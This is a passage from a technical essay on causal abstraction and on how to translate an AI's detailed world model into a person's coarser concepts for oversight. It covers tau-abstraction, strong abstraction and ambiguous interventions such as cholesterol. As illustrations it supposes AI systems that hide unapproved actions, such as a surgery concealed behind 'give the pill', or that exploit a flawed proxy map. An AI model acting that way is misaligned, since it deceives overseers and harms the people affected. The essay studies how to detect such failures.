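where m_i is the mismatch on the original data, r_coarse and r_fine are the budgets for shifting the two models' background values, and ‖T‖ is the most by which T can stretch a difference between two fine states. Maps that magnify small differences in the fine model therefore have weaker guarantees.

The experiments compared the method with a version whose radius is zero. The table gives the errors after the experimenters added heavy random noise to all the test data. Errors can be compared only within a row.

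| Task | Radius zero | Radius from the first guarantee | Best radius tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer simulation, linear | 1,291 | 2,928 | 982 |
| Lung cancer simulation, nonlinear | 877 | 808 | 122 |
| Battery manufacturing | 320 | 297 | 268 |
| Images of coloured digits | 22,201 | 215 | 48 |

The gain on images is large, and it holds under a change that the method did not model. When the experimenters rotated the images by 30 degrees, the relative error was 1,781% with a radius of zero and 28% with the best radius. The battery results differ by less than their spread across repeated runs.

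The third column is less encouraging. In the linear lung cancer simulation, the radius from the guarantee more than doubled the error. That radius was about 0.1 or less, while the best was 4. For images, the guarantee gave a radius of about 62, while the best was 20. The experimenters also set the constants in the formula by hand and identified the best radius from the results, which are not available to someone preparing an AI for a change that has not happened yet.

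This kind of robustness also offers some protection against false equations. If an equation in a model differs from the true one, the difference looks like extra noise in the background variables, and a large enough set includes that noise. A paid greeting would be an example of such noise. But the measured benefit was small. When the experimenters replaced the linear equations of the lung cancer simulation with sine curves, the error was 339 with a radius of zero and 327 with the best radius.

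Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, use a set that includes bounded changes to the equations. They study two populations described by the same variables, such as city patients who took part in a trial of a therapy and rural patients who did not. Where no exact map between the two exists, they use the error of the best approximate map to calculate an interval that contains the true effect for every population in the set. In their tests, the intervals contained the true effect when the set's radius was large enough to cover the actual change, though some were too wide to be informative. Stating the expected direction and size of the change in advance made the intervals several times narrower.

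Nobody has yet extended these intervals to a coarse model of human concepts. If someone did, an AI could report a range for a plan's pulled-back utility, and people could treat a very wide range as a sign that the translation had become unreliable.

### Whether the AI would stay inside the set

The first guarantee concerns sampling error. The set probably contains the distribution that produced the data, but the guarantee does not cover distributions that the AI will produce later. In the smile example, giving the device to a fraction p of people who lack it moves the distribution by a distance of √p. A radius of 0.11, one of those used for lung cancer, therefore includes worlds in which up to 1.2% of people wear the device. Across that set, the smile map is wrong about at most 1.2% of people, so its worst mismatch looks small. But an AI that maximizes utility under the smile map has a strong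 incentive to give the device to everyone, which moves the distribution by a distance of 1.

Designers could forbid plans likely to take the world outside the set. That would make the guarantee relevant but also rule out most large improvements, including a cure for a common disease.

Alternatively, the set could move with the AI's decisions. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, study predictions that change what they predict, as when loan applicants change their finances to suit a credit-scoring rule. They centre the set on the data that appear after each decision, then retrain. They prove that this process converges if, among other conditions, a small change in the decision moves the data distribution by a proportionally small amount.

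An AI that invents a device and distributes it widely could easily violate that condition, because a slight change in its policy may put the device on everyone or on no one. Wang and colleagues also point out that the response to a decision is typically observable only after deployment. Retraining on new data could reveal the smile map's error, but only after people were wearing the device.

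## Tau-abstraction and strong abstraction: interventions fixed by the state map

Uniform transformations still let the modeller choose the intervention map freely, and they allow the coarse model to contain states that match nothing in the fine one. Beckers and Halpern give an example of each problem.

Their first example has two models with the same two yes-or-no variables, say whether a patient takes a pill and whether the patient recovers. In the first model, patients recover exactly when they take the pill, while in the second the pill has no effect. The allowed interventions in the first model set the pill, and those in the second set both variables to the same value. The state map leaves every state unchanged, and the intervention map pairs "give the pill" with "give the pill and cure the patient". Both interventions produce a treated, healthy patient in every context, and the paired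 interventions that withhold the pill also produce the same state as each other. Each model is therefore a uniform transformation of the other, even though the pill works in only one of them.

Suppose the person believes the pill works, but the AI knows it is useless. The person approves "give the pill", and the AI gives the pill and also cures the patient by surgery. The patient recovers as predicted, but the person never approved the surgery.

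In the other example, the coarse model is a copy of the fine one with an extra variable, X\*, that influences everything else. When X\* is 1, the coarse model behaves like the fine one, and when X\* is 0, it can behave in any way. The state map copies the fine state and adds X\* = 1. The map is a uniform transformation whatever the coarse model predicts for X\* = 0, because no fine state maps to a state with X\* = 0. Beckers and Halpern object that the supposedly coarse model is more detailed than the fine one.

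### Deriving the intervention map

To fix the first fault, Beckers and Halpern calculate the intervention map from the state map. For a fine intervention that sets variables X to values x, the calculation has three steps:

1. List every fine state in which X has the values x. The other variables can take any values, including combinations that the equations never produce.
2. Translate each of these states with tau.
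3. Look for a coarse intervention "set Y to y" such that the translated states are exactly the coarse states in which Y has the values y. If one exists, it is the translation. Otherwise the fine intervention has no translation.

As a formula, omega_tau(set X to x) = (set Y to y) when

tau({v : X = x in v}) = {w : Y = y in w}

At most one coarse intervention can satisfy this, because different interventions allow different sets of coarse states. The table shows the calculation for the lit room and the election.

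| Fine intervention | Coarse states that remain possible | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove both bulbs | No lamp on, room dark or lit | Set A to 0 |
| Force the first bulb on | Lamp on, room dark or lit | Set A to 1 |
| Remove the first bulb | All four | Do nothing |
| Make voter 3 vote in favour | First group's total from 1 to 33, all else free | None |

An intervention on voter 3's vote alone still matches no coarse intervention. Neither does fixing 32 of the group's 33 votes, because two totals remain possible. Only an intervention on all 33 votes translates to one on the total.

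Removing the first bulb translates as "do nothing" because the calculation depends only on which states remain possible. It doesn't use the equations, so it doesn't reflect that removing a bulb makes darkness more likely.

One inference from the definition is that the derived map helps oversight, because the AI cannot secretly fix one of the person's variables. If a fine intervention fixes such a variable, the variable has the same value in every state in step 2, so the translated intervention must set it too. In the pill example, "give the pill and cure the patient" now translates as itself, and the person sees both parts. The AI can still hide changes to anything the state map ignores.

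### Tau-abstraction

A coarse model is a tau-abstraction of a fine one if it meets three conditions:

- The state map reaches every coarse state. Mathematicians call such a map surjective.
- Some context map reaches every coarse context and makes the two routes agree in each context, for every allowed intervention, with omega_tau as the intervention map.
- The coarse model's allowed interventions are exactly the translations of the fine model's.

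Every tau-abstraction is also a uniform transformation. The pill models fail the third condition, because "give the pill" now translates as itself, which is not on the other model's list of allowed interventions. The example with X\* fails the first condition. The derived map alone would not have excluded it, because "do nothing" would translate as "set X\* to 1" and the two routes would still agree.

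Tau-abstraction also excludes some of the bad state maps that uniformity permits. The verdicts in this table are inferences from the two definitions, with the same allowed interventions as before.

| State map | Uniform transformation | Tau-abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Translates every state as "room lit, no lamp on" | Yes | No |
| Reads both happiness and greetings from greetings | Yes | No |
| Reads happiness from smiles, in a model without the smile device | Yes | No |
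| Swaps "lit" and "dark" when both lamps are off | Yes | Yes |
| Reads happiness from happiness | Yes | Yes |

The first two maps never produce some coarse states. For example, the map that uses only greetings never produces a state in which a happy person ignores a greeting.

The smile map fails for a different reason. Its predictions match the correct map's until someone builds the device. But fixing a person's happiness leaves every combination of smiles and greetings possible in step 1, so the smile map translates "make this person happy" as "do nothing". Making an unhappy person happy changes both the smile and the greeting, so the two routes give different results. The correct map translates the same action as "set G to 1", and the routes give the same result. Tau-abstraction can reveal the error before the device exists, but only if the AI's model has a separate variable for happiness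 and the list of allowed interventions includes setting it.

The inverted map of the lit room passes because it only relabels the coarse states and so still reaches all of them. Excluding this map requires a longer list of interventions.

### Strong abstraction

Strong abstraction leaves no choice about which interventions to list. The list for the fine model contains every intervention that the derived map can translate, and the translations must include every intervention on the coarse variables. Several coarse variables may still depend on the same fine variables. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, Englberger and Dhami (2025) identify this as the difference between strong and constructive abstraction.

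This excludes the inverted map. One coarse intervention sets L to 0 and leaves the lamps alone, so some fine intervention has to translate to it, but none does under the inverted map. Forcing the AI's room dark fails because the map translates a dark room as lit whenever the lamps are off.

The correct map fails too. "Remove the first bulb" translates as "do nothing", so it is on the list, and the coarse model has to give the same result whether or not someone removes the bulb. But removing it darkens the room if only the first bulb is on and there is no daylight.

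The energy model from the previous section fails in the same way. With speed V, height H and mass M, the kinetic energy is K = ½MV² and the potential energy is P = 9.81MH. Fixing the mass leaves every pair of energies possible, because speed and height can still vary, so it translates as "do nothing". But for a 1 kg object at a height of 1 m, moving at 1 m/s, doubling the mass raises K from 0.5 to 1 joule and P from 9.81 to 19.62 joules. "Do nothing" cannot give both the old and the new energies in the same context.

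This example covers every coarse intervention under Beckers and Halpern's definition, although they write that it also fails to do so. Fixing speed and mass together translates to setting K, and fixing height and mass translates to setting P. The problem is that fixing the mass also affects the other energy.

The energies are still a sensible summary. They form a tau-abstraction if the only allowed fine interventions are doing nothing and setting all three variables at once. But this excludes many ordinary actions, such as throwing the object at 3 m/s. That action can't be translated into an intervention on the energies, because it makes the kinetic energy nonzero without fixing its value.

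A third example of theirs is equivalent to two rooms, each with its own lamp, and a corridor lamp that lights both. The person's model records only whether each room is lit. Switching off the corridor lamp leaves all four combinations of lit and dark rooms possible, so it translates to "do nothing" in the person's model, even though it may darken both rooms.

More generally, it follows from the definition that strong abstraction fails whenever the state map ignores a fine variable that affects something it does not ignore. Suppose a chemical in the water makes people ill, and the person's model includes illness but not the chemical. Adding the chemical leaves every coarse state possible, so it translates as "do nothing", even though people fall ill. To avoid this, the person's model would have to reflect every variable through which the AI could affect what the person cares about, and no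 human model comes close to doing so.

Even temperature fails if it is the average energy of the molecules in a gas and those energies have no upper limit. Stopping one molecule leaves every temperature possible, so the intervention translates as "do nothing". But in a litre of gas, stopping one molecule lowers the temperature by about one part in 10^22, and the definition requires an exact match. Beckers and Halpern count averages of arbitrary real numbers among the strong abstractions, but the same reasoning excludes them, because fixing one number still lets the average take any value.

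### Coarse interventions with no implementation

A coarse model can also fail because the AI has no way to carry out some intervention on it. Beckers and Halpern's example is a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. The coarse model contains two counts, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. To fix the upper count, the AI must fix all 5,000 pixels of the upper half, including the 2,500 it shares with the left half. The left count can then take only 2,501 of its 5,001 values, so no intervention on the pixels translates to setting the upper count alone.

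The AI can set both counts together by fixing the 7,500 pixels in at least one of the halves. Beckers and Halpern classify the model as a tau-abstraction if the list contains only such joint interventions and "do nothing". They point out that a single count of the black pixels in those 7,500 would give a strong abstraction but would lose the distinction between the halves.

Many things that people value overlap in this way. Someone may care both how many children have enough to eat and how many poor people have enough to eat. As long as some children are poor, setting one number restricts the values the other can take, but that is no reason to merge the two concerns.

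Overlap can be total, as in an example from *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) where the state map turns one four-valued fine variable into two yes-or-no coarse variables. Setting the fine variable fixes both coarse ones, so no fine intervention sets just one of them.

Other failures arise when the AI tracks objects and the person tracks places. Wentworth's review *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* uses a fluid as an example of a coarse summary of many particles. According to a later comment on the review, the fluid is not a tau-abstraction of the particles, so the definition seems to apply much more narrowly than expected.

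An example with people instead of particles, which is not from the review, shows one difficulty. Suppose the AI's model records which building each person is in, and the coarse model records only whether each building is occupied. "Empty the library" is a natural coarse intervention. But a fine intervention has to assign each person a location, so any intervention that guarantees an empty library also determines which other buildings are occupied. No fine intervention translates to emptying the library alone, so the coarse model is not a strong abstraction, even though it would work well for planning an evacuation.

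Some coarse interventions may not make sense. For example, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) ask in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* what it would mean to change the temperature of an ideal gas while keeping its pressure and volume constant.

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, extend causal models to logically connected variables. One of their models contains a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, with the conversion formula as a constraint. If the Celsius equation gives 35 degrees, setting Fahrenheit to 104 has no solution, because 104°F is 40°C. The modeller must first disconnect Celsius from its equation, and the constraint then makes it 40. They suggest joining a fine and a coarse model in the same way, with the state map as the constraint. In the pixel example, anyone setting the upper count would then have to specify which pixels are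 free to change.

### Choosing the intervention map again

Lorenz and Tull define strong abstraction differently. They still require every coarse intervention to be the translation of some fine one, but the modeller chooses which fine interventions to include and how to translate them, as long as "do nothing" translates as "do nothing". They argue that neural networks may spread a concept over many variables, and that a theory of abstraction should cover interventions that replace a variable's equation with another equation, not just with a constant.

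I infer from the definition that this change lets the correct map of the lit room pass, because the list can leave out removing a single bulb, and that it also lets the energies pass if the AI may choose the speed according to the mass. Setting V to √(2k/M) gives a kinetic energy of k whatever the mass is, and leaves the potential energy unchanged.

But the inverted map of the lit room also passes. With this map, we can implement "make the room dark" as "make the room dark if a lamp is on, and light if no lamp is on". The room then always comes out dark in the person's terms. A freely chosen intervention map can compensate for an error in the state map, which the derived map was meant to prevent. For choosing a state map, tau-abstraction with a carefully chosen list therefore looks safer than this version of strong abstraction and more usable than the original.

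### Situations that only the person can conceive

All these definitions require the state map to send at least one fine state to each coarse state. Zennaro explains this as requiring every coarse outcome to have an explanation in the fine model, and notes that researchers usually regard it as a standard part of abstraction. Lorenz and Tull consider it essential. When the coarse model is a person's, the AI's model must be able to represent every situation that the person's model can.

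The AI's model only needs to be able to describe a state. It can describe "lamp on, room dark", for example, even though its equations never produce that state without an intervention. The requirement on contexts is stricter, because every set of circumstances in the person's model must correspond to one in the AI's.

This requirement can penalize a person for allowing for possibilities that the AI's model rules out. One remedy for false equations was a model in which each person returns greetings always, never, only when happy or only when unhappy. Suppose that in the AI's model, paid people always return greetings and everyone else does so only when happy. The other two kinds of people then match no context in the AI's model, so the correct state map fails. Dropping the requirement for contexts would do little harm. If the person's probabilities come from the AI's through the context map,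 the unmatched contexts get probability zero.

The requirement for states can also exclude familiar concepts. An ordinary causal model with the two pixel counts contains the state "5,000 black pixels in the upper half and none in the left half", which no picture can match. About a quarter of all pairs of counts are impossible. The pixel model is a tau-abstraction only if the modeller removes these pairs, and a person whose concepts overlap in less obvious ways may not know which combinations to remove.

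An immaterial soul is a harder case, and this discussion of it is an inference from the definitions. Suppose a person is 70% confident that souls survive death. They value continued life at 1, death at 0.9 if the soul survives, and death at 0 if it does not. The AI's model contains only physical variables.

A state map could translate every fine state as one in which souls survive. The AI would then score a death at 0.9 and might accept a death for a modest benefit. Another map could translate every fine state as one in which souls do not survive, and a death would score 0. If the person's model treats survival as a background fact, both maps are uniform transformations, and they differ only on this point. Nothing in the AI's model can determine which to use. Neither map is a tau-abstraction, because each leaves half the coarse states with no fine state mapped to them.

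However, as with the happy ghosts, a search may find a spurious counterpart. Suppose the AI's model includes the orientation of a grain of dust on the Moon, which affects nothing the person cares about. A map that determines whether souls survive from the grain's orientation reaches every coarse state and can satisfy all three conditions. An AI using this map might turn the grain before letting someone die. The requirement guarantees that the concept has a counterpart in the AI's model, but not that the counterpart is the right one. If the person also believed that souls had particular causes and effects, this map would probably fail the conditions, but there would still be no correct map.

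The designers could instead remove souls from the person's model and average over the person's beliefs, which gives a death a value of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. De Blanc's maps, which send each new state to a probability distribution over old ones, can have the same effect. Averaging keeps the person's present attitude to death, but the value would stay at 0.63 even if the AI had excellent evidence about souls that would change the person's mind.

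Dropping the requirement would readmit the map that translates everything as the person's favourite state. It may be better to enforce it only for concepts that people are confident the AI's model can express, and to treat other failures as warnings. The derived intervention map makes these failures easy to detect, because "do nothing" translates as "do nothing" exactly when the state map reaches every coarse state. If the impossible pixel counts are included, "do nothing" has no translation. If souls always survive under the map, "do nothing" translates as "make souls survive". Designers who see that translation can ask the person how the AI should treat death if its model cannot represent souls, instead of leaving the answer to a search.

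## Which human-level interventions the map must respect

Tau-abstraction and strong abstraction start from interventions in the AI's model and work out what each one becomes in the person's. Designers can also start from the person's model, since they can ask people which interventions make sense to them, but nobody can list everything an advanced AI might do. For each of these coarse interventions, designers then look for its implementations, the fine interventions in the AI's model that translate to it.

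Longer lists of interventions exclude more bad state maps, but a list is too long if it includes a coarse intervention that has no implementation, such as setting only one of two overlapping pixel counts. It is also too long if a coarse intervention has several implementations with different results, because no coarse model can match them all.

### Four candidate lists

The longest candidate list contains every intervention that the person's model can express, as strong abstraction requires. A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has 3^20 of these, or about 3.5 billion, because each variable can be set to 1, set to 0 or left alone. The person has never thought about most of them, so disagreement over one is weak evidence against a state map. Some are also impossible. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a person's day by the hours spent on work, exercise,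 sleep and everything else. A standard causal model with these four variables includes the intervention "set all four to 7", which would require a 28-hour day. If the definition requires an implementation of that intervention, even the correct state map fails.

A shorter list contains only the interventions people could carry out themselves. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, note that one school of statistics generally assumes "no causation without manipulation" and so allows only some interventions. People have had the most chances to test their beliefs about the interventions on this list. But it omits interventions that a more capable AI could carry out. The inverted map of the lit room, which swaps "lit" and "dark" when both lamps are off, passes as long as nobody can force the room dark. The list also omits changes people care about but cannot yet make, such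 as to ageing. And it includes some interventions that are poorly defined. People can easily change their total cholesterol, for example, but different ways of doing so have conflicting effects.

Designers could instead list the coarse interventions the AI could bring about. This suits people who check the AI's plans in their own model. But the designers would have to predict the AI's abilities and would have no guarantee about any they missed. If they included everything, they would face implementations nobody has seen before. An AI might make someone happy with good company or with a new drug, but the person's beliefs about how happy people behave come from cases like good company. Each new ability can add an implementation that conflicts with the old ones, until no state map passes.

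The last candidate is interventions on the variables in a person's utility function, which are the things they value. In the lit room these are the light and the lamps, so the list includes forcing the room dark and rules out the inverted map. For someone who values happiness, the list includes making people unhappy, which was the only intervention that could rule out the smile map once a better device also made its wearers return greetings.

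This list helps only if people can recognize some implementations of its interventions without using the state map. For example, giving someone very bad news is one way to make them unhappy. Without such examples, the implementation could be chosen using the smile map itself, such as preventing people from smiling or returning greetings. The map would then translate everyone as unhappy and unresponsive, as the person's model predicts.

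A list based on values can also work when some of the person's beliefs are false, though this is an inference from the definition of an exact transformation. For example, the patient who cares only about heart disease wrongly thinks that total cholesterol causes it. If the list contains only "do nothing" and interventions on the disease itself, the correct state map passes as long as the patient's model has the right probabilities when nobody intervenes. The patient still can't use this model to judge diets. So designers may need only a short list to choose the state map, but a longer one before anyone can plan in the person's model.

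### Two ways to set total cholesterol

A toy version of the cholesterol problem shows what goes wrong with the longer list. Let A be a patient's LDL and B their HDL. The patient's model contains only total cholesterol, T = A + B, and a risk score, D. In the AI's model, D = A − B.

| Fine intervention | T | D |
|---|---|---|
| Set A to 100 and B to 60 | 160 | 40 |
| Set A to 120 and B to 40 | 160 | 80 |

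Both interventions translate to "set T to 160". In the patient's model, D can depend only on T and the context, which are the same in both rows, so no equation for D can give 40 in one row and 80 in the other.

Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), call an intervention ambiguous if it leaves the underlying causes undetermined in this way. In their example, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and total cholesterol is "medium" if exactly one is high. The risk of heart disease is 10% if only HDL is high and 80% if only LDL is high. Their figures imply a risk of about 48% in the whole population, so setting total cholesterol to "medium" could lower the risk to 10% or raise it to 80%.

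They consider four ways to answer someone who asks what this intervention does:

- give both numbers
- average them, using probabilities for the underlying levels
- reply "can't tell"
- give only one of the numbers

A randomized trial would produce the last answer, which they call misleading. Nothing in the trial would indicate that the result depended on how the researchers changed the total.

An intervention can be ambiguous for one outcome and not for another. In a second version of the example, a medium total gives a 30% risk of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high. HDL also causes another disease, with a risk of 90% when HDL is high and 20% when it is low. "Set the total to medium" now has a definite effect on heart disease and an indefinite one on the other disease. Total cholesterol is therefore an adequate concept for someone who cares only about heart disease, but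 not for someone who cares about both.

Statisticians know the problem from drug trials. Ibeling and Icard discuss a model that merges aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg into "took aspirin". They point out that the merged variable requires a standard assumption in statistics, that no treatment comes in versions with different outcomes.

Ibeling and Icard also identify a symptom that appears when the assumption fails. Setting a variable to the value it already has should change nothing, but in the merged model it can change the outcome. Suppose a patient takes a low dose of aspirin and recovers, but would not have recovered on a high dose. If "make the patient take aspirin" means the high dose, the merged model describes someone who took aspirin and recovered, but who would not have recovered if made to take aspirin. Ibeling and Icard prove that a finer model without such violations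 can always account for them. Designers could use this symptom to check a person's concepts. If making something what it already is would change an outcome the person cares about, the concept probably merges things that need to be kept apart.

### Repairing an ambiguous intervention

One repair is to restrict the list of implementations. If they all leave HDL at 60, then D = T − 120, and the patient's model can use this equation. If they all leave HDL at 40, the equation is D = T − 80. This works well for a clinic with a single drug, but an AI may have many methods. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of reducing traffic on a road, which either a strict speed limit or better public transport can do, but the speed limit sends drivers onto other roads. Someone who approves "less traffic here" with public transport in mind is protected only if the AI has to use public transport. The restriction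 therefore has to be a rule the AI follows as well as a condition in the definition.

Another repair is to split the variable, as medicine did. With LDL and HDL both in the patient's model, D = A − B holds for every implementation. But people then have to learn new concepts, and could need a great many if the AI has many unusual methods. Splitting can stop once all implementations of each coarse intervention have the same effects on what the person values, which may be long before the person's model is as detailed as the AI's.

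A third repair keeps the variable and puts a probability distribution over its implementations. If the two implementations in the table are equally likely, "set T to 160" gives an average risk score of 60. That is a good prediction for a large group of patients whose doctors choose between the two at random, but it is 20 points too low if an AI always raises LDL to 120 because that is cheaper.

### Projected abstractions

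*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* develops the third repair into a general method and gives a rule for choosing the distribution. The paper starts from a requirement of existing definitions that it calls the abstract invariance condition. Under this condition, two fine states may translate to the same coarse state only if their consequences also translate to the same thing. Any summary that drops information with relevant effects violates the condition. Researchers can rarely check whether it holds because they seldom know the true fine model.

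In the paper's main example, two insurance companies sell three plans, two cheap and one expensive. Insurers approve 90% of claims under one cheap plan and 10% under the other. The plan with the 90% approval rate makes up 80% of the cheap plans that the more reputable company sells, but only 20% of those that the other company sells. The coarse model records only the company, whether the plan is cheap or expensive, and whether the claim succeeds, so "Give this customer a cheap plan" is ambiguous between the two cheap plans.

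The method builds a coarse model, called a projected abstraction, in four steps:

1. Split the plan into a visible part, cheap or expensive, and a hidden part, which says which cheap plan it is.
2. Make the hidden part a background variable of the coarse model.
3. Give each possible hidden value the probability it has in the fine model, given the visible part and the direct causes of the plan. Here the only direct cause is the company.
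4. For each coarse equation, reassemble the full plan from its two parts, apply the fine equation and translate the result.

Without hidden common causes, the rule in step 3 says that a coarse intervention "set X to x" uses the implementation v with probability

P(v | v translates to x, direct causes of X)

A customer given a cheap plan has a claim approved with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 at the reputable company and 0.26 at the other.

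The coarse model now needs an extra causal arrow from the company to approval. In the fine model, the company affects approval only through the plan, but when someone fixes the coarse plan as "cheap", the company still affects which cheap plan the customer gets. The paper tested whether such arrows matter using images of coloured digits, which it summarized as light or dark. A neural network trained without the extra arrow could not learn the correct probabilities, while the error of one trained with it fell as the data increased. A person whose concepts are too coarse may therefore have to accept new causal beliefs to keep those concepts.

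The paper considers several other rules and rejects them:

- Using the overall proportions of the two cheap plans gives 0.5 for both companies if they are equally large, which ignores an obvious difference between them.
- Using the plan that each customer would have bought anyway gives no answer for those who would have bought the expensive one, and usually nobody can observe what a customer would have bought.
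- Counting only the claims that would succeed under both cheap plans, or all those that would succeed under either, gives the lowest or highest possible figure. The paper considers it unlikely that a researcher would mean either of these.

The lowest figure is more attractive to someone checking an AI's plan, because the paper's rule assumes that implementations occur as often as they did before anyone intervened, while an AI chooses its implementation. The paper's simplified cholesterol model shows the difference. The probability of heart disease is 90% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is high, and these two cases are equally common. The paper's rule therefore gives "make exactly one of them high" a 50% risk, but an AI that does this by raising only LDL creates a 90% risk. The paper's theorem that the two models agree is still true, but it applies to an agent that picks implementations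 at random with their original frequencies.

Assuming the worst implementation would guard against this, but almost every coarse intervention has a terrible one: an AI could light a room by setting it on fire. The worst case is therefore informative only after designers have restricted the implementations. Alternatively, the AI could say which implementation it intends to use, and the person's model could use that instead of the old frequencies. The person's prediction would then be correct if the AI was honest and its fine model was right.

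### Averages and the direction of causation

It can even be ambiguous which of two variables is the cause. Janzing and Garrido Mejia show this with two pairs of variables and their averages. For a concrete version of their example, suppose one person's mood depends entirely on how much they exercise, while another person's mood affects how much they exercise. A coarse model contains only the two people's average amount of exercise and average mood.

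Someone who can act only on the first person will find that more exercise improves the average mood, and that changing the mood directly has no effect on exercise. They will conclude that exercise causes mood. Someone who can act only on the second person will conclude that mood causes exercise. Each is right about their own actions, but neither conclusion holds for everything an AI can do if it can act on both people.

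Janzing and Garrido Mejia propose defining causal direction by a set of elementary actions. Under their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation. Their example is a hutch of rabbits, where X is the total amount eaten in a day and Y is the amount eaten per rabbit.

| Situation | Actions that change both and preserve the relation | Actions that change only one | Direction |
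|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of food | Giving an appetizer | Adding rabbits raises the total | Amount per rabbit causes total |
| Too little food | Providing more food | Adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit | Total causes amount per rabbit |

An AI that ended the shortage would reverse the direction of causation. Someone who had learned about rabbits during the shortage would then have a model with the causal arrow backwards, even though their concepts of "total" and "per rabbit" were clear.

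This is a reason not to test a state map by requiring the person's causal beliefs to hold for everything the AI can do. Designers could record which actions and conditions each belief comes from, and require agreement only for similar actions. Other actions would need a different check, such as asking people directly about the outcomes.

### Quantities linked by definition

A person might want to add LDL and HDL to their model while keeping total cholesterol. Beckers and colleagues point out that a standard causal model allows interventions on all three at once, such as setting LDL to 100, HDL to 60 and the total to 170. Their models with constraints, like the one with two temperature scales, exclude such settings.

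Their operation of disconnecting a variable from its equation can also remove the ambiguity, as the toy example shows. Suppose LDL is 120 and HDL is 60, so the total is 180. To set the total to 160, the modeller must let one of the other two change. Disconnecting LDL lowers it to 100 and gives a risk score of 40. Disconnecting HDL lowers it to 40 and gives a risk score of 80. The person's own model now contains two interventions instead of one, and the person can approve one and reject the other.

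*Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) takes a related approach, specifying the interventions under which each relation holds. An ordinary causal equation stops applying when someone sets the variable it determines, but LDL and HDL should add up to total cholesterol under any intervention.

The hours spent on different activities in a day are linked in the same way. Janzing and Garrido Mejia note that nobody can separate the health effect of working longer from the effect of losing the sleep, exercise or other activity it displaces. Splitting variables doesn't help, because work, sleep, exercise and other activities are already separate variables in the model. A person who asks an AI to help them exercise more has to say what the extra time should replace, or leave that choice to the AI.

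### Interventions that change a rule

Most of the interventions so far fix a variable at a value, but many human actions are less definite. For example, a campaign may make people more likely to vote without determining whether any particular person does. *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* (Massidda, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) extends tau-abstraction to "soft" interventions, which replace a variable's equation with another.

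A soft intervention on the fine model can become an ordinary one on the coarse model. In one example, the fine model multiplies two whole numbers, and the coarse model records only whether each number is even. The product is even exactly when at least one of the numbers is. Doubling the second number does not fix its value, but the result is always even, so the intervention translates to "set the second number to even".

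Translation becomes harder if the coarse model allows soft interventions too. Suppose the first two numbers are never both odd, and the AI replaces the third number with their sum. Two rules in the coarse model fit equally well:

- The third number is even exactly when the first two are both even or both odd.
- The third number is even exactly when the first two are both even.

These rules differ only when both numbers are odd, which never happens in any context. The basic extension of tau-abstraction therefore lets the AI's intervention translate to either rule. However, the second rule would fail if the AI made both numbers odd, because their sum would be even. Massidda and colleagues remove the ambiguity by also requiring agreement on combinations of values that the equations never produce. An AI that creates new situations needs this stronger version, because a person might otherwise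 approve a rule that matches the AI's intervention only in familiar situations.

Their soft interventions cannot add new causes, so the definition still leaves out many conditional plans. For example, it excludes "Remove the bulbs only if there is daylight", because the bulbs in the lit room do not otherwise depend on daylight.

### Mapping questions down or actions up

Designers who start from the person's model also have to decide what to translate. Lorenz and Tull distinguish two kinds of abstraction. A downward abstraction maps each question in the coarse model to a question in the fine one. These are general questions, such as "What happens if someone sets T?", which leaves the value of T open. An upward abstraction maps specific fine interventions to coarse ones, and may leave some untranslated. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. Lorenz and Tull argue that many of the best-known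 definitions are more fundamentally downward, though they are usually presented as upward.

A downward abstraction must satisfy the following equation for every fine input x, where "Fine" and "Coarse" stand for the answers that the two models give:

tau(Fine(x)) = Coarse(tau(x))

In the cholesterol example, the question about setting T becomes a question about setting A and B. The inputs (100, 60) and (120, 40) both translate to T = 160, so the right-hand side of the equation is the same for both. The equation fails because the left-hand side gives a risk score of 40 for one and 80 for the other. An upward abstraction can avoid the failure by leaving (120, 40) off the list.

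Downward abstraction is therefore better at exposing ambiguous concepts. It also makes it harder for a bad state map to supply its own implementations, because the designers must name the fine variables that correspond to each of the person's variables. In the smile device example, the smile map identifies happiness with smiling. The person's model predicts that making someone happy will make them return greetings, but making an unhappy person smile does not have this effect, so the map fails. To pass, the intervention on happiness would have to control greetings too, but greetings correspond to a different variable in the person's model.

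Designers could use the two kinds of abstraction for different purposes. They could choose the state map with a downward abstraction that covers only questions about things people value, which leaves out the question about setting T. When the AI later proposes a particular treatment, they could use an upward abstraction to check whether it has the effects the patient's model predicts. If it doesn't, the patient should judge the treatment by its translated outcome rather than by its description as "lowering cholesterol".

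## AI actions with no counterpart in the human's model

Designers can also start from the AI's actions and ask how each one translates into the person's model. If the state map fixes the translation, as in tau-abstraction, an action may have no translation, or it may translate as "do nothing" even though it changes something the person cares about. A missing translation is easy to notice, but when an action translates as "do nothing", the person's model simply predicts that everything will go on as before.

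The house with a lamp in each of two rooms and a corridor lamp that lights both contains examples of each failure. Switching off the corridor lamp is invisible. Switching off the first room's lamp has no translation, because it rules out just one of the four coarse states, "first room lit, second room dark", and no coarse intervention leaves exactly the other three possible. (Beckers and Halpern list only switching off both room lamps as untranslated here, but their definition gives the same verdict for either one alone.)

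"Do nothing" is often the right translation, for instance when the AI turns a grain of dust on the Moon. To find the cases where it is wrong, designers can compare the translated outcomes with and without the action. Write M(u, i) for the fine state in context u under action i, and M(u) for the state if nobody intervenes. An action that translates as "do nothing" is harmless to the person's predictions if, for every context u,

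tau(M(u, i)) = tau(M(u))

This test follows from the definitions and uses only the fine model and the state map, so the AI can run it even if the person has false beliefs about causes.

### An omitted link in a causal chain

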